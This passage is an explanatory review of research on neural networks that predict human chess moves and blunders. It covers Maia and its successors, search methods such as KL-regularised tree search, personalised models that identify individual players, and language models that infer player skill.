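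To see how well the models predict mistakes, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted the test positions by how much the human's move had reduced the chance of winning. Every model's accuracy tended to fall as the moves got worse. Nearly every Maia network was more accurate than every version of Leela across the whole range, including blunders. Stockfish at depth 15 could not have matched any of these blunders, because the researchers defined blunders using its estimates and it never chooses a move that it rates so low.

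Part of the fall in accuracy comes from counting only the predictor's top choice. Suppose that 70% of players find the best move in a position, 20% take a pawn and lose their queen, and 10% play various harmless moves. The ideal predictor's top choice is the best move, so it matches 70% of the players and misses every blunder, even though it gives the pawn capture a probability of 20%. A predictor that doesn't detect the trap might also give the best move 70%, but spread the remaining 30% evenly over thirty other moves, so that the capture gets 1%. Both predictors have a move-matching accuracy of 70%, but when a player takes the pawn, the first has a loss of 2.3 bits and the second a loss of 6.6 bits.

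*Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) presents a newer model and reports that it systematically underpredicts blunders, as all earlier models of human chess do. It explains this by saying that blunders are rare and therefore count for little in training, so the model favours sensible moves. That explains why a blunder is seldom the model's top choice, but it doesn't show that the model gives blunders too little probability, because log loss is lowest when each move's probability equals its true frequency, however rare the move is.

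McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether the player was about to blunder, but not which move they would play. They used games that Stockfish had already analysed, about a tenth of all games on the site. The training data held 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. The test set held 9 million of each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board.

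It reached 71.7% when it also received the players' ratings, the share of time each had left and Stockfish's estimate of the position. This gain may not come from information about the player alone, because Stockfish's estimate is part of the correct analysis of the position. The reported figures do not separate the estimate's contribution from that of the ratings and clocks.

In another test, the researchers took positions that occurred more than ten times in their data and predicted whether more than 10% of the people who faced each one had blundered. Their best network was right 76.9% of the time, again on a balanced test set. They suggest this task is easier because grouping many decisions averages out some of the chance in each. The positions are also different. Almost all of them came from the opening or the end of a game, since exact positions rarely recur in the middle.

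Predicting whether a player will err and predicting which move they will play are different tasks. A move is a blunder only by comparison with the best move, so nobody can label the training data for the first task without an engine. The move a player chose is simply a fact in the record. The two are connected by a sum:

P(blunder) = the total of P(m) over every move m that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 points.

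Maia supplies the probabilities P(m), and an engine is used to determine which moves belong in the total. In the invented position, Maia could learn from the games alone to give the pawn capture a probability of 20%, and its forecast would be just as good if the capture were harmless. Similarly, you can predict the answers of the pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, even if you don't know which answers are wrong. Maia may still have information about which moves are good, since that information might help a network predict what people will play.

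The blunder network learns from labels that depend on the correct answer, but it may not compute that answer itself. For example, it could learn that people often blunder when many pieces are under attack.

If the probabilities and the engine were perfect, the sum would perfectly forecast how often people blunder. In practice, when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg used their move-prediction models to predict blunders, the specialised networks did far better, even though Maia had been successful at predicting which moves people play.

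### Maia-2 and steadier predictions

Each of the nine Maia networks was trained separately, so their predictions for the same position can change erratically as the rating rises. They may predict that players rated 1100 will find the right move, that players rated 1300 will miss it and that players rated 1500 will find it. People usually improve more gradually.

Tang and colleagues replaced Maia's nine networks with one, Maia-2, which takes both players' ratings as input along with the position. This is called skill conditioning. The ratings affect which features of the position the network gives weight to, so it can learn that experts and beginners respond to different things on the same board. Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2 on 169 million games, including many between players of unequal strength, which the original Maia's training data left out.

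On the positions in the table above, Maia-2 matched 53.25% of human moves, averaged over the three groups of players, while the best single Maia network matched 51.39%. When Tang and colleagues trained Maia-2's design on only the games available to the original Maia, it reached 52.74%, so they credit about three quarters of the gain to the design and the rest to additional data.

They also measured perplexity, which is the number of equally likely moves that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. It falls when a model gives more probability to the move a person played, even if that move was not the model's top choice. On a separate set of positions, perplexity was 4.67 for the best Maia network and 4.07 for Maia-2, or about 2.2 and 2.0 bits per move.

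Maia-2 improved most on mistakes. Tang and colleagues compared the probabilities that Maia-2 and Maia 1900 assigned to the moves people had played. Maia-2 usually assigned the higher probability, and its advantage was larger for blunders and smaller errors than for the best moves. It also matched people's moves more often than the older networks did at most levels of move quality, though all of them matched bad moves less often than good ones.

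Maia-2's predictions also change more consistently with rating. In 27% of a sample of positions, its probability for the correct move rose at every step up in rating, compared with 1% for the original networks. In an example puzzle from Tang and colleagues, one move is checkmate. Maia-2 gave that move a probability of 22% for players rated 1100, rising to 45% for players rated 1900. The original network for 1100 solved the puzzle, but the one for 1700 did not. Tang and colleagues did not force Maia-2's probability for the correct move to rise with rating, and in most positions it did not rise at every step.

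The network also learned to treat the two ratings it receives differently. Changing the rating of the player to move changed its top choice in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating did so in at most 6%.

### Maia-3, Allie and GPT-3.5

The current version is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Chessformer*. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It receives the ratings, the current position and the seven previous positions. CSSLab's *Maia-3* page offers the trained model for download, and users can set both ratings and see a list of the moves a person would most likely play.

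Monroe and colleagues compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had taken from fast Lichess games in 2022. Zhang and colleagues had also built Allie, the previous best predictor, which reads a game as a sequence of moves. They started its training from GPT-2, a small language model trained on text. One version also searches ahead through possible moves.

| Model | Parameters | Receives earlier moves or positions | Human moves matched |
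|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | Yes | 57.1% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | Yes | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest of the three main versions | 5 million | Yes | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | Yes | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| Maia, network nearest the player's rating | 92 million in nine networks | No | 51.6% |

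GPT-3.5, a model trained mainly on text, predicted human moves more accurately than a network built for that purpose. As far as Zhang and colleagues know, OpenAI did not train it specifically to play chess. They used a version that continues a text instead of holding a conversation, gave it each game in standard written notation and took its next move as the prediction. They replaced its rare illegal moves with random legal ones.

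The comparison was unequal. GPT-3.5 is much larger than Maia and may have seen a lot of chess in its training text. It also received the full list of moves, while Maia had only the board. Monroe and colleagues found that adding seven earlier positions raised their small model's accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had gained about 3 points from earlier moves. GPT-3.5 led Maia by 2.1 points, so the earlier moves could account for much or all of that lead.

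On the other hand, GPT-3.5 seems to have had worse information about the players. The sample prompt in Zhang and colleagues' paper lists Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, with ratings of 2900 and 2800, but the model had to predict the moves of ordinary Lichess players. It might therefore have been more accurate with the correct ratings. Either way, a model trained on text can predict people's chess moves fairly well, including some of their mistakes.

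GPT-3.5 is also an old model. Siu and Istead still used it for their own tests in *UniMaia* (2026) because the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had observed in 2023 that newer GPT models often produced illegal moves. That observation is too old to show how well the language models of late 2026 would predict chess players.

### Newer models and different test sets

*ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) returned to separate networks, one for each of fourteen rating bands. Each has only 9 million parameters and receives the recent moves, the player's rating and the time left on the player's clock. On almost 4.8 million positions from April 2026, each from a different game, ChessMimic was more accurate than Maia-2 in every band. Its accuracy fell between those of the 5-million-parameter and 23-million-parameter versions of Maia-3. Skill conditioning in a single network is therefore not essential for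 good predictions, although it makes them steadier.

Tarun Kumar S reports that Otter, which uses the last 20 moves and the clock, matched players' moves 55.23% of the time. A version with neither input matched 47.61%. Adding the previous moves raised that to 52.85%, and adding information about time accounted for the rest of the gain. Both inputs helped at every rating. Time pressure is a useful clue to what a person will do, separate from the correct answer and from the player's lasting habits.

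Otter's 55.23% isn't directly comparable with Maia-2's published 53.25%, although Tarun Kumar S compares them. Otter's test positions come from different games, give equal weight to eleven rating bands and include the opening moves that the Maia studies leave out. The gain from using earlier moves may also be larger than usual, because the version of Otter without them was weak. It scored well below Maia-2, which doesn't use earlier moves either.

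Allie matched 55.7% of moves in its own test without search, but 57.2% when Siu and Istead tested it on positions from the original Maia study. Maia-3 is 1.4 points ahead of Allie on the positions they share, but comparing Maia-3's 57.1% with Allie's 57.2% would make the two models look equal. Small differences between models are informative only when the test positions are the same. *Matilda* (2026), a project that adds search to Maia-3, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves as of June 2026.

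### Why no model can reach 100%

A predictor has to give the same move for all players about whom it has the same information. In the invented position with the trap, a predictor that has only the board and a rating can match at most 70% of the players. The highest possible accuracy over a whole test is the average share of players who choose the most popular move, given the information the predictor has. More information raises this limit if it helps distinguish players who will choose different moves, as a record of one player's earlier games might.

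Even complete records of a player would leave some uncertainty about their moves. Johnson notes that the same person in the same position may choose differently on different days, depending on their mood, their opponent and other things missing from the model's data. So if a model's accuracy is 57%, a better model could not necessarily predict the other 43% of moves, and nobody knows exactly what the highest possible accuracy is.

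What most improves prediction probably differs between weak and strong players. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy levels off at around 50% for weaker players, and that larger models help little with them. Earlier positions help more, probably because they give information about the player. For strong players, earlier positions add less, and a larger model helps several times more than it does for weak players. For very strong players, Maia-3 improved on the best earlier model without search by up to 5 points.

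Monroe and colleagues' explanation is that weak players' moves are simple to model but inconsistent, so that much of the remaining prediction error is due to chance. They think strong players are more consistent but choose moves based on deeper features of the position, which a small network misses. They inferred this from the accuracy of different models and did not measure how often players repeat their own choices. If they are right, improving predictions for weak players mostly requires more information about the person, while improving them for strong players requires a model that is better at chess.

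## Adding look-ahead to a model of human moves

If Monroe and colleagues are right about strong players, making a model better at chess should make it better at predicting those players' moves. One way to test this is to add look-ahead to a network that predicts human moves. Two groups did this with Maia and got opposite results. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had the networks explore ten lines of play before choosing a move, accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and exploring more lines made no difference. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added search to the same networks, and accuracy rose.

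### How the search uses the human network

Both groups used the kind of search found in AlphaZero, called Monte Carlo tree search. It consists of a number of playouts. Each playout starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position it has not visited before. The network then estimates who will win from there, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the program updates the average value of every move along the line. At each step of a playout, the program follows the move with the highest score:

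score = average value so far + c_puct × (human network's probability for the move) × √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + visits to this move)

The second term favours moves that people often play and that the search has rarely tried, and the setting c_puct controls how much this term counts. If c_puct is very large, the search divides its visits among the moves nearly in proportion to the human network's probabilities. If it is small, the division depends almost entirely on the estimated values. The program predicts the move with the most visits.

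In these experiments, both the probabilities and the estimates of who will win come from Maia, not from an engine, so any extra ability comes from looking ahead.

Jacob and colleagues rely on an earlier mathematical result, which shows that the shares of visits approximately maximise

expected result − λ × (penalty for departing from the human network's probabilities).

The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much higher the average log loss of the new probabilities would be than that of the human network's own if people moved exactly as the network predicts. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows without limit as the new probability of a common human move approaches zero. The weight λ is proportional to c_puct, and with 50 playouts it is about one seventh of c_puct.

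Suppose the human network gives 60% to capturing a pawn and 40% to a quiet retreat. The search values the retreat 0.4 higher, which is 20 percentage points of winning chance if there are no draws, so the capture is a blunder. Maximising the expression above raises the retreat's probability from 40% to 47% with a c_puct of 10, 54% with 5, 70% with 2 and 90% with 0.5. If 60% of players take the pawn, the network's forecast was already right, and any amount of search makes it worse. If 70% see the danger and retreat, a c_puct of 2 gives the best forecast, and 0.5 makes the retreat's probability too high.

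### Results with 50 playouts

Jacob and colleagues tested three of the Maia networks, each on players at the level it was trained on. They also trained a network on about 73,000 professional Go games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. The table shows the percentage of human moves matched.

| Players | No search | c_puct = 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
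| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | **51.3** | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | **52.9** | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | **54.3** | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | **58.5** | 58.1 | 57.1 |

For players rated 1100, the best setting gains 0.2 points, barely more than the margin of error, and the worst loses 3.7. For players rated 1900, the best setting gains 1.1 points and the worst loses 0.8. The best value of c_puct is also lower for the stronger players, so the search that best fits their moves departs further from the human network.

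This explains much of the conflict with the 2020 result. According to Jacob and colleagues, the Maia researchers had used the settings of a standard engine, which are designed to win games. But even the worst setting in the table loses less than the 5 to 10 points that Maia lost in 2020, so c_puct may not be the only cause. Programs also differ in the value they assume for moves the search has not yet tried. With ten playouts and perhaps thirty legal moves, most moves remain untried, so that assumption could have a large effect.

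Every setting in the table made the program stronger. With c_puct at 2, the 1900 network scored 88% against the same network without search, and it also predicted people's moves best. At 0.5 it scored 94% but predicted people's moves less well than it did without search.

Search also improved the probabilities as a whole. Jacob and colleagues measured cross-entropy, the average log loss on the moves people played. With search, it fell from 2.13 to 2.11 bits per move for players rated 1500, from 2.08 to 2.05 for players rated 1900, and from 2.00 to 1.96 for Go professionals. With c_puct at 0.5, cross-entropy was higher than without search in all three cases. For these figures, they solved for the best probabilities directly instead of using visit counts, because the log loss based on visit counts is infinite when the search never visits the move a person played.

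A strong player that has not learned from people is no substitute for a model of human moves. The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself. Jacob and colleagues found that three of its networks, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level, matched only about 35 to 43% of professional players' moves.

The gain may not carry over to every game. Jacob and colleagues used a similar penalty in Diplomacy, a seven-player game in which everyone moves at once. Their program's score was about 1.4 times that of a network that copied people, but it predicted human moves no better.

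### Search in proportion to thinking time

People think longer about some moves than others. Zhang and colleagues' model, Allie, predicts both the move a person would play and how many seconds they would spend on it. The predicted and actual times have a linear correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect. The version with adaptive search runs playouts in proportion to the predicted time, averaging 50 per move.

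This raised Allie's accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 55.9%, and a fixed 50 playouts per move did just as well. The improvement appeared only for players rated about 2300 or higher. Maia-3, which uses no search, was later more accurate than both versions of Allie, so a better network added more accuracy than look-ahead had.

The effect on playing strength was much larger. The Lichess trial that also included Maia covered 7,483 games against 2,412 people. In it, Zhang and colleagues set Allie to play at each opponent's rating and compared its results with that rating.

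| Version of Allie | Average gap from opponents' rating | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| 50 playouts for every move | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Playouts in proportion to thinking time | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie played like a 2500-rated player most of the time but lost pieces in ways that such players don't. It picked moves at random according to their probabilities, so it sometimes played an unlikely bad one. That may explain some of the losses but probably not all, because a version that always played its top choice at the 2500 setting still performed at only 2260. These failures barely lower accuracy, which counts every move equally even though a single blunder can decide a game. Against 1100-rated players, where Allie needed no such correction, the search made it slightly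 too strong.

### How far ahead people look

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether experts look further ahead than novices. In classic studies of chess, Adriaan de Groot found that masters calculated little more than weaker players, and William Chase and Herbert Simon attributed the masters' advantage to perception, meaning that masters noticed the right moves to consider. If that were the whole explanation, adding search to a model of human moves should improve its predictions about equally at every skill level.

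Chess is too complex for researchers to measure easily how far ahead a player has looked. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a simpler game, in which players try to get four pieces in a row. Its model of a player estimates the value of a position from simple features, such as two connected pieces with empty squares around them, and explores the most promising moves first. By fitting such a model to people's moves, researchers can estimate how deeply each person searches. The study found that players search more deeply as their skill improves, according to *Searching for answers*, a commentary on it (Gobet and Waters, 2023).

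Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied people who had never played the games in question. They asked 238 people to judge how fair each of 121 board games would be, from the rules and a picture of the empty board, then compared those judgements with the outcomes of games simulated with model players. A model player that looked one move ahead accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average judgements from game to game, about as much as the noise in the data allows. One that looked about five moves ahead and valued positions in a more refined way was closer to perfect play but accounted for 65%, and one that moved at random accounted for 47%. The one-step model also generally captured the moves that novices made.

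These studies offer a good explanation for the pattern in the chess results. A network that picks a move without searching ahead leaves out most of what a strong player calculates, and a moderate search supplies some of it. A weak player calculates less, so the same search soon finds dangers that the player missed. But neither study measured how far chess players look ahead, and Jacob and colleagues could not observe what their players were thinking.

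In Jacob and colleagues' chess data, search improved accuracy more in games with longer time limits, which let people calculate more. For players rated 1900, the gain was 0.8 points with three minutes per player, 1.3 with five and 1.7 with ten. For players rated 1500, the gains were 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Rating is the same within each group, so the differences suggest that the amount of calculation matters, and not just some other feature of strong players.

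A player who is almost out of time can hardly calculate. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describes a network that uses clock information and predicts moves 1.34 points more accurately than Maia-3 overall, and 4.92 points more accurately in the most severe time trouble. Shuffling the clock information removed 4.3 points of the time-trouble advantage. Maia-3 never trained on positions from time scrambles, so the comparison with it is partly unfair. The shuffling test avoids that problem, but it cannot show whether the network learned that hurried players look less far ahead or learned something else about them.

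### Giving Maia-3 an engine's analysis

In the experiments so far, someone had to choose how strongly the search would override the human network. *Matilda* sets this through training. It uses Stockfish to evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 rates most likely, then passes the evaluations to a small additional network. That network learns from human games how much to raise or lower each move's probability, and it can learn to ignore the evaluations if they don't help predict human moves.

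To measure how much Stockfish's evaluations help, the project trained two copies of the small network on the same games of players rated 2800 or higher, and gave the evaluations to only one copy. They lowered the log loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1% for 2900 to 3000 and by 9.6% above 3000. The copy without them improved on Maia-3 by only about 0.5%, so extra training on elite games explains little of the gain. A fully trained version raised accuracy for players above 3000 from 61.1% to 68.2%.

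There are two reasons to be cautious about the results at the highest ratings. Maia-3 was trained on few games by players at that level, so the engine had more errors to correct. Also, most accounts rated above 3000 in the raw data belonged to chess programs or to people Lichess had marked as cheats. The project removed these accounts, but any undetected cheats would make Stockfish look better at predicting human moves than it is.

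The chess test provided engine evaluations only for players rated 2500 or above, so it could not show whether the evaluations would help predict weaker players' moves. A parallel test in Go included weaker players, though still strong amateurs. Adding a KataGo search changed the log loss by about 0.1% or less for the amateurs, but lowered it by 1.8% for professionals in 2014 and 2015 and by 2.2% for professionals in 2025. The earlier professionals played before strong Go programs were available to study with, so they can't have memorised the programs' moves.

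Extra ability therefore helps a predictor roughly in proportion to how much the person calculates. Ability beyond that level makes predictions worse if a fixed setting forces the predictor to use it, as with Maia at a low c_puct. If the predictor can learn how much weight to give the search, the excess ability does almost no harm but doesn't improve predictions, as with the Go amateurs.

The project also divided positions from players rated 2800 or higher by whether the player chose Stockfish's top move, and by whether Maia-3's top move was at least a pawn worse than the best move.

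| Move the person played | Maia-3's favourite move | Positions | Change in log loss from adding Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish's top choice | At least a pawn worse | 886 | 41.3% lower |
| Stockfish's top choice | Sound | 23,317 | 21.4% lower |
| Another move | At least a pawn worse | 1,673 | 3.8% higher |
| Another move | Sound | 23,456 | 4.2% higher |

The whole benefit came from positions where the person played Stockfish's move. When the person played another move, the evaluations made the forecast slightly worse. Many of those other moves were good, but they included all the mistakes.

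The published breakdown shows that, even among some of the best players in the world, an engine's analysis improved the forecasts of their best moves but not, on balance, the forecasts of their other moves. Knowing the correct move could still help predict which mistake a person will make. Stockfish's evaluations may have improved the forecast of which errors are likely, for example by showing which bad moves look tempting, while making the predicted chance of any error too low for the people who then went wrong. The breakdown combines these two effects, so the figures don't rule this out.

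## Predicting one player's own mistakes

None of the chess models described so far has learned about a particular person. They can usually narrow the choice to a few moves, but often can't tell which one a given player will choose. For players rated below 1100, Tarun Kumar S's model Otter ranked the move played first 49.5% of the time and in its top five 86.1% of the time. If the second half of the stronger claim is right, information about the individual should close part of that gap.

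### Personal versions of Maia

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, tested this by fine-tuning Maia on the games of single players, which means they continued training the finished network on new data instead of starting from random numbers. Their main test used 400 Lichess players with average ratings between 1000 and 2000, each of whom had played at least 20,000 games. They trained one network per player on 80% of the player's games and tested it on held-back games, ignoring the first five moves by each side.

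The personal networks correctly predicted 4 to 5 percentage points more of each player's moves than the ordinary Maia that best predicted that player. They predicted other players' moves less well than ordinary Maia did, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. They also kept their lead throughout the game, although only 0.02% of positions after fifteen moves by each side had appeared in the training games, so memory of repeated positions doesn't explain the gain either.

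The personal networks also kept their advantage at every level of move quality, including serious blunders. The personal network usually gave a higher probability than the comparison network to the blunders people had played.

The paper reports that average perplexity outside the opening fell from 2.15 to 1.95. These figures are probably bits per move, because it gives 0.92 for the opening and a perplexity cannot be below 1. If so, learning about the player lowered the average by about 0.2 bits per move.

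### Recognising players by their blunders

To identify which player had played a set of 100 games, the researchers then ran all 400 personal networks on those games and chose the one that predicted the most moves correctly. This identified the right player 98.3% of the time, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. When they used only blunders, which by their count were about 35% of all moves, accuracy rose slightly to 98.9%. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022), McIlroy-Young, Wang and Sen report 98% accuracy among thousands of players, also from 100 games, using a network trained specifically to recognise players.

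The size of a player's errors is much less useful for identifying the player. A simple classifier that used only an engine's estimate of how much each move lost found the right player at most 1.4% of the time. In the formula for the best forecast, these players differ mainly in q, the way their errors divide among the possible wrong moves, and much less in e, how often they err.

Much of the evidence comes from the opening, where players repeat themselves. Accuracy from 100 games was 95% without the first five moves by each side and 55% without the first fifteen. The researchers compare the 98.9% for blunders with the result for whole games, so it may partly reflect players repeating the same poor opening moves. Those mistakes are still predictable, but they are weaker evidence of how a person errs in a new position.

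A small advantage per move is enough to identify someone because it accumulates. Suppose a personal network matches 55% of its own player's moves and every other network matches 50%. McIlroy-Young and colleagues prove that the right network will come first with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of moves exceeds

(24 / ε²) × (ln n + ln(1/δ)),

where n is the number of players and ε is the relative advantage, here 0.1. For 400 players and δ = 0.1, this gives 2,400 × (5.99 + 2.30), or about 19,900 moves. The bound is cautious: 100 games, or roughly 4,000 moves by the player, were enough in practice.

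These results make it harder to divide errors into systematic and random ones. A blunder that only one player in a thousand tends to make may be a habit, which a model trained on that player's games could predict but a model of the whole population would treat as chance.

### General skill and personal habits

McIlroy-Young and colleagues expected a 1500-rated player's personal network to turn out better if they started from Maia 1500 than from Maia 1900. In a trial with ten players, the choice of starting network made little difference, even between Maia 1100 and Maia 1900. Starting from random numbers made the results significantly worse.

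This suggests that the personal networks rely on two kinds of information. The first is what Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 have in common, such as how the pieces move and which moves people tend to notice. Even tens of thousands of games by one person didn't replace it. The second is how the person plays, which the network can learn from that person's games. The player's level seems to belong to the second kind, since a long record of someone's moves also shows how strong they are. But all ten players had played more than 40,000 games, so the trial doesn't show whether the starting level matters when the record is short.

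### How many games it takes

The gain depended heavily on the length of the player's record. The table groups players by the minimum number of games they had played, but in most groups the researchers trained on fewer games than that minimum.

| Games played, at least | Median number used for training | Nearest ordinary Maia | Personal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,176 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
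| 5,000 | 2,432 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 10,000 | 5,081 | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20,000 | 7,587 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 30,000 | 10,292 | 52.0% | 56.7% |
| 40,000 | 13,116 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Fine-tuning on about a thousand games made the predictions worse. The researchers suspect overfitting, in which a network learns chance patterns in a small sample as if they were habits. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that five thousand games take about 1,000 hours to play and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many.

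Their system, Maia4All, needs far less data from each new player because it first learns how players differ from one another. Maia-2 represents each of eleven rating bands with a list of numbers. Tang and colleagues gave a separate list to each of 1,100 well-documented players, 100 from each band, and trained the network on up to about 2,500 games per player. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar of these 1,100 players and averages their lists. The system then adjusts that average to fit the new player's moves, without changing the rest of the network.

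With 20 games from each new player, Maia4All matched 53.2% of their later moves, 1.9 points more than the nearest Maia and 1.8 more than Maia-2. Adjusting Maia-2 directly on the same games improved it by only 0.4 points. When Maia4All started from the average for the player's rating instead of from similar known players, it matched 52.5%, so using similar players added 0.7 points beyond what rating provided. With 500 games from each player, the full method matched 53.7%.

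Tang and colleagues call this 250 times more efficient than the earlier method, comparing 20 games with 5,000. But the earlier method typically used 2,432 games for training in that group, which makes the ratio closer to 120. Either way, 20 games are enough to show which known players someone resembles, but getting the full 4 or 5 points has so far required thousands. Given 20 games by one of the 1,100 known players, the matching network could also identify the player 89% of the time. So 20 games can be enough to identify someone but too few to predict most of what is peculiar to them.

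### Sixteen champions and the limits of move-matching

Personalizing a model has improved its accuracy less for the strongest players. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 champions, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. This raised average move-matching accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. The starting point was Maia-2's rating band for everyone above 2000, which approximates a world champion poorly.

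Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that move-matching accuracy, which counts only a model's top choice, misses part of a player's style. If a player attacks in 40% of similar positions and defends in 60%, a model that always predicts defence gets the best possible score but never attacks. They therefore compared the distribution of a model's moves with the player's. They described each move by the board before and after it, then reduced that description to a point on a 15 × 15 grid. Finally, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of points, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones with no overlap.

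| Compared with the champion's training games | Moves matched | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Maia-2 adapted to the champion | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Adapted Maia-2 with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The champion's own other games | – | 0.046 |

Search made the individual predictions much worse but brought the overall mixture closer to the champion's. Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that search and the reduction to a grid may have smoothed the distribution without making it more like the champion's. The 19-point fall in accuracy is also far larger than the losses in earlier experiments with search. On average, the best model was about as far from its champion as the two most similar champions in the study were from each other, a divergence of 0.101.

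A model can match the mixture and still assign the errors to the wrong positions, which matters more for forecasting mistakes. Log loss detects both faults because it scores the probability of each move in the position where the player made it.

### Errors that other players don't share

Suppose ten players often reach a certain position. Each finds the good move 40% of the time and otherwise plays a favourite bad move, which is different for each player. Across the group, the good move has a probability of 40% and each bad move has 6%. A perfect model of the group will always predict the good move as the most likely one, even though each player plays a bad move 60% of the time.

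The model still assigns probability to the mistakes. Its average loss is 2.96 bits, and giving it the player's name would lower that to 0.97 bits and raise its accuracy from 40% to 60%. If all ten players favoured the same bad move, the model would already predict that move, and the player's name would not improve its prediction.

*Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* (Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues) gives this averaging as the reason each Maia plays above the level of the people it learned from. It compares Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Common mistakes survive the averaging. When a player makes a blunder as bad as losing a queen for nothing, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time. The University of Toronto CSSLab (2020) points out that if weaker players differed from stronger ones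 only in making more random blunders, no model could have captured a style of play typical of 1100-rated players.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied the averaging directly. They trained three language models, each with 50 million parameters, to continue the written moves of Lichess games. The models learned only from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively, and were given no ratings. They then varied the temperature, which controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as its probabilities indicate. Near 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

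At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both performed at a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players it was trained on. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's best move from 22.6% to 29.6%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions where avoiding a blunder mattered most.

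The paper proves that a temperature of 1 cannot produce this effect in an idealised setting where any given move is equally likely to have come from each player. A model that picks moves according to the players' average probabilities gets the average of their results, which can't be higher than the best player's. Always picking the most probable move can do better, but only if good moves are more common than each particular mistake. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states this condition as uncorrelated errors.

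That condition may explain the failure of the third model. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that moves in common positions varied less in the games of players rated up to 1500 than in the two lower-rated collections. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. They describe the improvement as the removal of errors and do not claim evidence of new abstract reasoning. A model can therefore play better than everyone it learned from, even when those people are its only source of correct moves.

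### What a language model can learn about a writer from the page

A personal Maia learns its player's habits during training, whereas a base model continuing an unfamiliar person's text can infer that person's habits only from the preceding text and from what it has learned about people in general.

A language model can infer a chess player's rough skill from moves alone. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on the moves of 16 million games, without the players' ratings. Karvonen then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from a network's internal activity, on positions between turns 25 and 35. The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

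The model's own play also seems to depend on this estimate. It won 69.6% of games against Stockfish's weakest level from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. Adding the internal pattern associated with strong players raised its win rate in those games to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves had led the model to predict weak play.

A player's last few moves probably help mainly by showing what the player is trying to do and roughly how strong they are. Personal habits take longer to show. When Monroe and colleagues increased the number of earlier positions from 7 to 31, a small version of Maia-3 predicted no better. Cutting Otter's record from 20 moves to 5 lowered its accuracy only from 55.2% to 54.0%. Personal networks, by contrast, kept improving over thousands of games.

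Authors can be identified faster from their prose. Tang and colleagues trained a classifier on books by 100 prolific authors, and it identified the right author for 94.7% of passages of 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words). Identifying one of 100 equally likely authors takes 6.6 bits of information, and a classifier that accurate must get at least 6.0 of them from the passage. However, it was trained on the same authors' work and may have used subject matter and characters' names as well as style.

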